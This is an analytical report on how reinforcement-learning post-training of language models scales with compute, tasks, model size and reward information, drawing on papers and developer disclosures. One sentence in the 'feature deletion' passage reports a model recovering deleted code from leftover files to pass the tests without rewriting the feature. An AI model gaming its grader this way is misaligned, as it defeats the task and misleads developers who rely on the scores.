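To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on repeated passes through about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run and checked whether the rest followed it. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate stayed close to the curve over the next 50,000. A power law, the kind of formula researchers use for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same half of the run, it predicted that the model would eventually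 solve every problem.

The prediction was right about the curve flattening, but this was a fairly easy test. According to the fitted values, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 hours and 98% at 100,000, so there was little left to predict. A further 100,000 hours would have added about one percentage point at most.

### What raises the ceiling

The comparison between runs is the most useful part of the study for developers. Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied it.

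| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the differences in the table are probably real. The larger model gained the most, and it passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the compute. Longer attempts and bigger batches slow improvement at first but lead to a higher final score. After 4,000 hours, the standard run has made about 70% of its eventual gain and the run with bigger batches only about 15%, so a developer who compared them at that point would choose the one with the lower ceiling.

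Changes to the algorithm gave less consistent results. In early tests of up to about 4,000 hours, two of them raised the fitted ceiling a good deal. The first was to calculate the model's last layer more precisely, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This reduces a mismatch that arises because developers usually generate attempts with one piece of software and compute the updates with another. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio that GRPO uses for clipping. The second was a newer clipping method, CISPO, which limits the weight of tokens whose probability has moved too far but still learns from them.

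Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included penalties for long answers, how the algorithm averages over tokens and attempts, and how it normalises advantages. Generating new attempts while the previous update was still running also sped up training, because fewer processors sat idle.

But when Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from the finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 hours, all the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other. Even restoring the older clipping method or the lower precision made little difference to the final level. They suggest this is because the ingredients overlap. For example, precision matters a lot with a loss function that is sensitive to small errors, and much less with CISPO. The early ceilings may also have been unreliable, since those runs were short and some of them became unstable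 soon afterwards. Either way, the evidence that model size, attempt length and batch size raise the ceiling is stronger than the evidence for any single algorithmic trick.

A fitted ceiling applies to one model, one set of tasks and one recipe. Allowing longer attempts changed the ceiling, so a value of 0.61 doesn't mean that a model with eight billion weights can never learn to solve the other 39% of the problems. The ceiling also depends on how hard the test problems are. When performance levels off during a run, more of the same training will bring little, and the developer has to change the model, the tasks or the method.

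### Straight lines and how far they reach

Some developers report log-linear growth instead, in which every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. For example, *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that training made the model more reliable without narrowing its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that its reasoning did not narrow, because the base models tested by Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

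Meta also counts steps, which aren't the same as compute. If attempts get longer in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps. Then 100 times the compute gives only ten times the steps, and the line is half as steep when plotted against compute. But Muse Spark's training penalised long reasoning, and on some tests its answers got longer, then shorter, then longer again, so there is no simple way to convert steps into compute.

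A straight line can't continue forever, because no pass rate exceeds 100%. It may be the middle of an S-shaped curve. In the invented example with B = 1, a straight line fitted only to the results from 100 to 10,000 hours predicts 0.83 at 100,000 hours, while the true value is 0.70.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws on their Qwen3 14B runs. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, where the curves were often almost identical, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, but the run with added coding problems began to flatten, so that law increasingly overestimated its scores. Up to twice the compute, predictions were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under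 simplifying assumptions, both laws approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a good fit so far is weak evidence about which law will hold later.

A developer planning to use ten times as much compute needs predictions that reach further than a doubling. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extrapolated successfully across increases in compute of up to 100 times, but for small networks that play video games. They predicted Elo ratings, calculated from simulated matches between agents, because game scores didn't extrapolate well. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would win nearly 80% of their matches. However, in one of the games the best model size sometimes fell as compute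 grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect a scaling law in every environment. The performance of language models trained on many kinds of task at once could be even harder to predict.

### Model size, pretraining and attempts per problem

Larger models also learn faster from the same compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on 50,000 mathematics problems. They tracked the share of test problems that a model fails, L, and found that it roughly follows

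log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

Here N is the number of weights, k(N) is how fast failures decline, and E(N) sets the level of the line. In the paper's fit, ten times the compute removes about 10% of the failures of the 7-billion-weight base model, 20% for 32 billion weights and 23% for 72 billion, so the advantage of size levels off. At equal compute, the 32-billion-weight model was ahead of the largest one for a while because it got through more training steps. The formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, but an S-shaped alternative in the same paper fits the data about as well.

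In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model learned about as much from a small set of problems repeated up to 25 times as from the same total number of problems without repeats. With 100 repetitions, it overfitted.

How much a model gains from RL compute also depends on its pretraining. Cursor had only three data points for this. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using chess to keep the cost down. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with a single best move at each turn. Models with lower prediction error after pretraining scored higher on puzzles after the same amount of RL compute. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL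 compute. A language model with a billion weights, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

As the total training budget grew, the best pass@1 came from putting a larger share of it into reinforcement learning. For the smallest chess model in this comparison, the best share rose from 5% to 32%. But reinforcement learning hardly improved pass@16 in the larger models, and more pretraining often improved it more. Shen and colleagues note that a run's ceiling can't be determined while its performance is still rising, so they fitted straight lines to most of their runs.

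Within a run, the developer has to divide the compute between problems per batch, attempts per problem and training steps. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how best to divide it. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, the best number reached 512, and using up to 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit.

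On hard problems, which the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem was smaller. Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include a rare success, but they also use much of their compute on problems the model never solves. Smaller groups leave room for more updates on the problems it sometimes solves. If the goal is to solve each hard problem at least once in four attempts, larger groups are better.

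The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On the easier set, changing the number of problems moved the test score by 1.9%, while changing the number of attempts moved it by 9.2%. On the hard set, the figures were 2.2% and 3.1%. Khatri and colleagues had found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when they kept the batch size fixed, but that is a narrow range. Making more attempts per problem also seems to limit how much learning one problem hurts performance on others, since it spread the gains more evenly across problems in the *IsoCompute Playbook*.

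### RL compute and inference compute

A developer can also get better answers by using more compute for inference, for instance by letting the trained model reason for longer. In his November 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to get the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute.

The estimate comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, showing scores on versions of the AIME competition. The last column below gives the average gain for each tenfold increase in training compute.

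| Chart | What increased | By how much | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 | Inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 and o3 | RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Since the line for RL compute is about half as steep, the same improvement takes four tenfold increases instead of two. Based on the exact numbers in the table, going from 20% to 80% would take 4,000 to 8,000 times more RL compute, which Ord rounds up to 10,000.

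Ord supports this by comparing models at different answer lengths. O1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL compute. O3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a software benchmark and a science benchmark. He thinks this fits the same pattern, but he has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3. The models may also differ in their pretraining, which Shen and colleagues found to matter.

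Ord concludes that reinforcement learning was good value only because developers had started with so little of it, and that multiplying it further will soon be too expensive. Future gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use of the model.

But the two kinds of compute aren't really interchangeable. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. Training somewhat improved results at the same output length, but its larger effect was to let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Without the training, extra tokens would have helped much less. The exchange rate can therefore only apply to tasks where a model has already learned to benefit from thinking longer.

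Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, and that harder tasks tend to need longer outputs. But it considers the figure of 10,000 poorly supported, because Ord reads it off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord does reproduce a later version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of about 100. But with so few points, the slope is still uncertain, and small errors in the slope become large errors in the multiple. If the line for RL compute were twice as steep, the figure would fall from 10,000 to 100.

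Better algorithms could plausibly make the performance curve much steeper. Epoch AI points out that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL curve rises more than twice as steeply as the GRPO curve. OpenAI also had little reason to save RL compute when it made o1 and o3, since RL was a small part of the total cost.

However, those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, and the ScaleRL curve flattens after its steep part. OpenAI's line shows little flattening over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, probably because OpenAI improved its tasks and methods between the two models. If so, Ord's slope already includes some of the progress that Epoch AI expects to improve it.

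Epoch AI also disputes that the cost of longer reasoning will be a lasting burden, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five per year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in practice.

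Falling prices are a good answer to the claim that high costs will last. A task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 in a year if prices fall at the faster rate. But falling prices are little help in predicting how much another tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance, and people who want the newest abilities will still have to pay the high initial price.

Ord's comparison is a reasonable description of OpenAI's models up to 2025. On these tests, multiplying RL compute raised performance clearly less than multiplying inference compute by the same factor. His figure of 10,000 is unreliable for forecasting later models, because the slope depends on the algorithm, the tasks and the pretrained model, all of which developers keep changing. Epoch AI is right about that, but it has no measurements from large commercial runs showing that the slope has improved.

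## The compute and training tasks that further growth needs

The cost of another tenfold increase in RL compute depends on how much of a model's training is already reinforcement learning. If RL compute is a fraction s of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten multiplies the total by

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

The table sets pretraining compute at 1.

| RL compute at the start | Total before | Total after | Growth of the total |
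|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because developers started near the top of this table. Ord supposes that RL compute rose from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase that added only 9% to the total. He estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025, and that this had at most doubled the cost of training. If RL and pretraining started with equal compute, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000.

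Ord also estimates how much RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, for which OpenAI used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Older estimates treat 100 times the training compute as equivalent to roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. At Ord's conversion rate between inference and RL compute, matching that gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which nobody can afford. But this figure combines two rough conversion rates. If RL compute were as effective as inference compute, a thousandfold increase would be enough. Total training compute would then grow to about 11 times its original level for a developer that starts with 1% of it in RL, and to about 500 times for one that starts with equal shares of RL and pretraining.

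### What developers have disclosed

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described spending on the RL stage as "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. Few developers have published a figure for this spending since.

| Model | Released | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Under 4% |
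| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning | About 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | All post-training | Over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | All post-training | Over 100% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | All of Cursor's own training | About 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | All of Cursor's own training | About 570% |

The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in xAI's launch video, and Ord reproduces the chart. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a lower bound for post-training as a whole, including supervised fine-tuning. It attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little compute at this stage.

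Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports 20 times as much reinforcement learning (RL) as for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. If RL compute ended up equal to pretraining compute, it started at 5% of that amount, and the increase raised total compute by a factor of 1.9, from 1.05 to 2 times pretraining compute. Another twentyfold increase in RL would raise the total by a factor of 10.5, to 21 times pretraining compute. Cursor found that scores on its internal benchmark kept rising, most of all on hard problems, and concludes that it can continue to scale RL for coding with predictable results, but it gives no numbers for how scores rose with RL.

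The last two rows have weaker sources. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. That leaves about three quarters for Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. Cursor's share in both cases includes further pretraining on code, so the RL share is smaller. Cursor also didn't have to pretrain Kimi K2.5, so its costs rise almost in proportion to its RL compute. A laboratory that pretrains its own models has more reason to weigh RL against pretraining.

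The largest laboratories publish very little about how they divide their training compute. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached equal shares for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Signal to Noise put post-training at 80% of the training compute for leading models in early 2026, but had the figure second-hand. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's expense for the first half of the year, taken from its October 2026 filing for a public share sale, but an outsider can't tell from that total how much went into reinforcement learning.

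Even a published figure for reinforcement learning's share of training needs care, because its share of the calculations can differ from its share of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%, because it spends so much time generating text. Their appendix instead gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. Taking the middle of each range, the same number of calculations costs two to seven times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

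Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If a final run takes 10% of the budget and its cost rises to 5.5 times the original while nothing else changes, the whole budget grows by only 45%. This makes a tenfold increase in RL compute easier to afford than the table of totals suggests. But spending on experiments tends to grow as well. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, reports that post-training took about nine days and that the developers ran each stage several times, because there was too little theory for choosing the right settings in advance.

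### How to divide the compute

In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. In this model, noise in the labels for intermediate steps makes RL more worthwhile. Both results could hold if the chess experiments stopped before the decline. Neither result shows where the decline would begin for a large language model, so they don't show that Cursor has spent too much on its own training.

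Developers also have to decide how to use their RL compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used for generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. A larger model uses more compute for every token, so the same total allows fewer attempts or updates. Wilhelm therefore wants papers to report how they divided their compute as well as the total.

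### Building an environment

More compute is of little use without suitable tasks. To make a bug-fixing task, a developer takes a code repository as it was before someone fixed a bug and packages it with an operating system and the necessary tools, usually in a Docker container, which runs the same way on different machines. The grader runs tests that fail at the start and must pass after the repair. It also runs tests that already pass and must continue to do so, to catch repairs that break something else. The developer has to remove later versions of the code so that the model can't look up the fix. According to Barber and Denain, building a coding environment this way is cheap enough that many contain only one task.

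An office task requires a working copy of the software. To train a model to build a pivot table of revenue by region, for example, a developer has to supply a realistic spreadsheet program, raw data, an instruction and a correct table to check the result against. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $20,000 for a website replica, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy can serve hundreds of tasks, and a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds only $1,000 to the cost of each. The copy has to work, however, and one researcher complained that many developers have AI write a buggy website that is useless for training.

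Running the environments is also a large task. Agent training for Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, used 51 million isolated virtual machines, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. By comparison, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its whole training run, and most of them didn't need a virtual machine.

### Prices and quality

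Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. In rare cases, a complex software task costs $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and a customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on one task. A high estimate helps the company justify high prices. But if the figure is roughly right, buying lower-priced tasks can cost more per useful task. For example, if 40% of $200 tasks are useless but only 10% of $1,000 tasks are, each useful task costs, including compute, about $4,300 ($2,600 / 0.6) at the lower price and about $3,800 ($3,400 / 0.9) at the higher price.

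In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion at Mechanize's rate. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes report summarised by EconoTimes (2026) in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers many kinds of data, with no separate estimate for environments.

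Barber and Denain's interviewees saw quality control as the main obstacle to growth. They could find experts, but struggled to manage them and to check that contractors did the work themselves instead of handing it to a language model. One founder said revenue was limited only by how fast the company could produce tasks of the required quality. Researchers who use the tasks made the same complaint, so it doesn't come only from sellers, who have an interest in calling quality scarce.

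The interviewees also expected demand for tasks to shift. Mathematics tasks are easy to produce, and two interviewees thought they were becoming less important or that training on them carried over poorly to other abilities. Coding tasks are becoming more like a programmer's daily work, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as a repository. The interviewees expected the fastest growth in office workflows, such as expense reports and customer records, and in longer tasks that span several applications. Longer tasks cost more to build and run, because the grader has more to check and each attempt uses more compute.

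### Why a fixed set of tasks wears out

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the lower limit for a task's pass rate at 2–3%. Below that, most groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and it becomes hard to tell a difficult task from a broken one. A developer can find out which it is by asking a second person to solve the task without seeing the solution.

The upper limit is about 70% because a model that already succeeds that often has less left to learn from the task, and may learn more from a harder one. The task still provides a strong training signal at that rate, since practically every group of 16 contains both successes and failures, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5.

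As the model improves, its tasks move through this range. Suppose, for illustration, that training multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor.

| Pass rate at the start | Odds multiplied by 10 | Odds multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 70% | 96% | 99.6% |

By the last column, tasks that the model passed only 2% of the time at the start are almost too easy to be useful for training. The most useful tasks are now those it originally passed once in 1,000 attempts, but a developer who removed everything below 2% before training no longer has them. This is a reason to keep some very hard tasks in the set, as one of the interviewees recommended, and to measure pass rates again during the run.

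According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones while the run continued. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Tan and colleagues found that repeating old tasks helps only for a while.

### Ways to enlarge the supply

Some developers share their environments. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training tools, pays outside contributors bounties for environments and maintains a public hub for them. The bounties cover well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. The company's *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* provides a complete training recipe and the software to run it. Open collections spread the cost of building environments over many users. But a benchmark is no longer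 a fair test of a model trained on environments made from it.

Using models to generate tasks could produce many more of them. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Buying 85,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $17 million to $170 million. This comparison assumes that the generated tasks are as good as purchased ones, which depends mostly on their graders.

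Cursor generates training tasks by "feature deletion", which starts from software that already has a thorough set of tests. An agent removes the code for one feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model must then write the feature again, and the tests that covered it serve as the grader. Each task has a solution, because the deleted code passed the tests, but the tasks are limited to things that programmers have already built. When Cursor generated these tasks in large numbers, the model also found ways to recover the deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it.

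Models can also help set up environments and check tasks. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to install the software that a repository needs and to verify that it runs, which Cursor calls autoinstall. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the software company Cognition tripled the number of its environments for the coding model SWE-2 and used earlier checkpoints of the model to make the verifiers stricter. A better model can improve the training material for the next one, but people still have to find the faults that the checking model misses.

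In self-play, the model sets its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), a model wrote short programs and then answered questions about them, such as what a program would output for a given input. Running the program showed whether the answer was right. The model also earned a reward for setting each task. This reward was zero if the model always or never solved the task, and otherwise one minus its success rate, so a task it solved 20% of the time earned 0.8. Tasks should therefore get harder as the model improves. The models trained this way got better at both coding and mathematics without any tasks written by people. But the method only works where a program can check the answer, and a task can be hard without teaching the model anything useful, as with a long chain of arithmetic.

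### Gains from more training and more tasks

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are useful to compare because both started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. The score on Cursor's benchmark chart rose from about 52% to 63%, according to Build Fast with AI. If the two published compute shares count the Kimi base in the same way, the compute for Cursor's own training less than doubled, from 3 to 5.7 times that of the base model. Much of the gain probably came from the new tasks and from changes in method, such as written hints at the point where an attempt went wrong. Cursor didn't publish a run that separates these causes.

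Cognition trained two models from Kimi models that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The table combines the results from SWE-2 with those from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026).

| Model and base | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, from Kimi K2.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SWE-1.7, from Kimi K2.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% |
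| SWE-2, from Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-2, from Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-2, from Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Pan and colleagues regard the first set of gains as evidence against a "post-training ceiling". Moonshot's developers had argued the opposite. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, they gave Kimi K3 2.8 trillion weights because they thought open models would reach a ceiling if developers kept refining reinforcement learning on base models of about a trillion weights.

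The table gives some support to both. Cognition's extra training raised Kimi K2.7's score by 12 points on FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition designed. Moonshot's next model, K3, scored 14 points higher than K2.7 before Cognition trained it, though K3 also had its own reinforcement learning, so its size doesn't explain the whole gain. Cognition then trained K3 on three times as many environments and added only six points. That gain may have been smaller partly because the reward subtracted a penalty for cost. At its medium setting, SWE-2 beat SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode at 81% lower cost.

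Terminal-Bench 2.1 left less room to improve. SWE-1.7 had 32% fewer failures than its base model, and SWE-2 had 38% fewer than its own, so by this measure the later training was no less effective. Terminal-Bench 4 leaves much more room. SWE-2 gained about six points on it but still scored less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.1 (55.8%) or GPT-6 Astra (57.9%).

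## Learning from one score per attempt

A developer who can't afford much more compute or many more tasks can still try to help the model learn more from each attempt. An attempt by Cursor's Composer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and ordinary RLVR gives the whole attempt a single score. Working out which steps led to that score is a problem researchers call credit assignment.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt fails because of one bad step in ten, training makes all ten steps less likely. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from Thinking Machines, a company that sells access to training tools, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic question. The score doesn't show whether the model got the order of operations wrong or made a calculation error.

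Training works anyway because the errors average out. A helpful step occurs more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over time training makes it more likely. But this takes many attempts. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and the model makes 100 attempts with the step and 100 without it. The measured difference has a standard error of about seven points, so a real benefit of ten points barely stands out from chance. Detecting a one-point benefit equally well would take 100 times as many attempts.

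Much of this effort goes into tokens that don't determine the outcome, such as the routine algebra after the model chooses a method. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, prove that the information a token carries about the outcome can't exceed the model's uncertainty when it chose the token. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on one class of tokens at a time. Reinforcing only the tokens the model was confident about in successful attempts took 5.5 times as many steps to reach a given average score on the 2024 AIME as reinforcing only those it was uncertain about. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on the confident choices did worse than the base model, so updates of this kind may cause some of the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found.

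### The information in a pass or fail

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to show that tasks with a success rate of 50% are the most informative. The last column of the table spreads the bits over an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

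| Chance of success | Bits per attempt, at most | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.00008 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 |

When the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a success carries 6.6 bits of information. Each failure carries only about 0.014 bits, because the model was expected to fail. The formula doesn't include the attempt's length, so a longer attempt takes more compute without making its score more informative.

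The same reasoning applies to a whole training run. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, when the model can already guess most of the text. Reinforcement learning with attempts of 10,000 tokens offers less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that an attempt needs a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about three million. He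 expects models trained with reinforcement learning to improve a great deal on the tasks they are trained on and less on everything else.

### Whether bits measure what a model learns

Ord warns that these numbers are only upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from web text. The bits also differ in value, since a model can nearly always use the information that it failed but gains little from the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

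*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how few bits a large improvement can take. The researchers froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Fixed matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the model's weights. Training with GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

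Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method makes the model learn. Supervised fine-tuning gives equal weight to every token in a worked solution, including many details, such as phrasing, that don't affect whether the answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, the reward rises only with features that lead to correct answers, and the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts.

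In another table of the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K, so part of the gain there may come from learning the expected answer format. But training 13 numbers also helped on harder problems, raising the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord's argument, claims that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts does worse than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. If bits per token were what mattered, fine-tuning should do much better. The essay gives no figures, and the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of bits per token, because fine-tuning on successes discards the failures, which GRPO also learns from.

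RL also trains the model on its own attempts, so the feedback covers the mistakes it tends to make. A model that imitates someone else's solutions practises only in the situations that writer got into. If it makes an early mistake that the writer never made, it has had no practice in recovering.

So bits per token are a poor measure of the value of training, but they still give good reason to expect that RLVR needs a capable base model. The 13 numbers were enough because Qwen already had most of the ability it needed, and 208 bits could not teach a model English or the facts of chemistry. The reply to Ord also accepts that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way, though in exactly the right direction.

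### Why longer tasks are harder to learn from

The shortage of information is worse for longer tasks. Suppose each step of a task takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the attempt.

| Steps | Chance of success | Tokens per successful attempt | Bits per million tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 17,000 | 97 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 650,000 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17 million | 0.5 |

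A task ten times as long yields almost 200 times less information per token, because each attempt uses ten times as many tokens and its result is far more predictable. The single score is also spread over ten times as many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for credit assignment (working out which steps contributed to the score), finds that the problem gets harder at each stage from single answers to agents that use tools.

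Long attempts also take longer to produce a score. If the developer keeps updating the model while a long attempt runs, the attempt comes from an outdated version by the time it is scored. This harms training much more for language models than it did for the game-playing programs of the 2010s.

Developers can avoid part of the loss by choosing long tasks that the model already completes about half the time. The information per token then falls only in proportion to the task's length. The example also leaves out that real models can detect and fix a failed step.

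The growing length of attempts also matters for Ord's comparison of scaling slopes. If reinforcement learning supplied 10,000 times less information per token throughout a run, its performance curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. The curve gets flatter only if the information per token falls during training, as it does when attempts get longer.

### Scores for parts of an attempt

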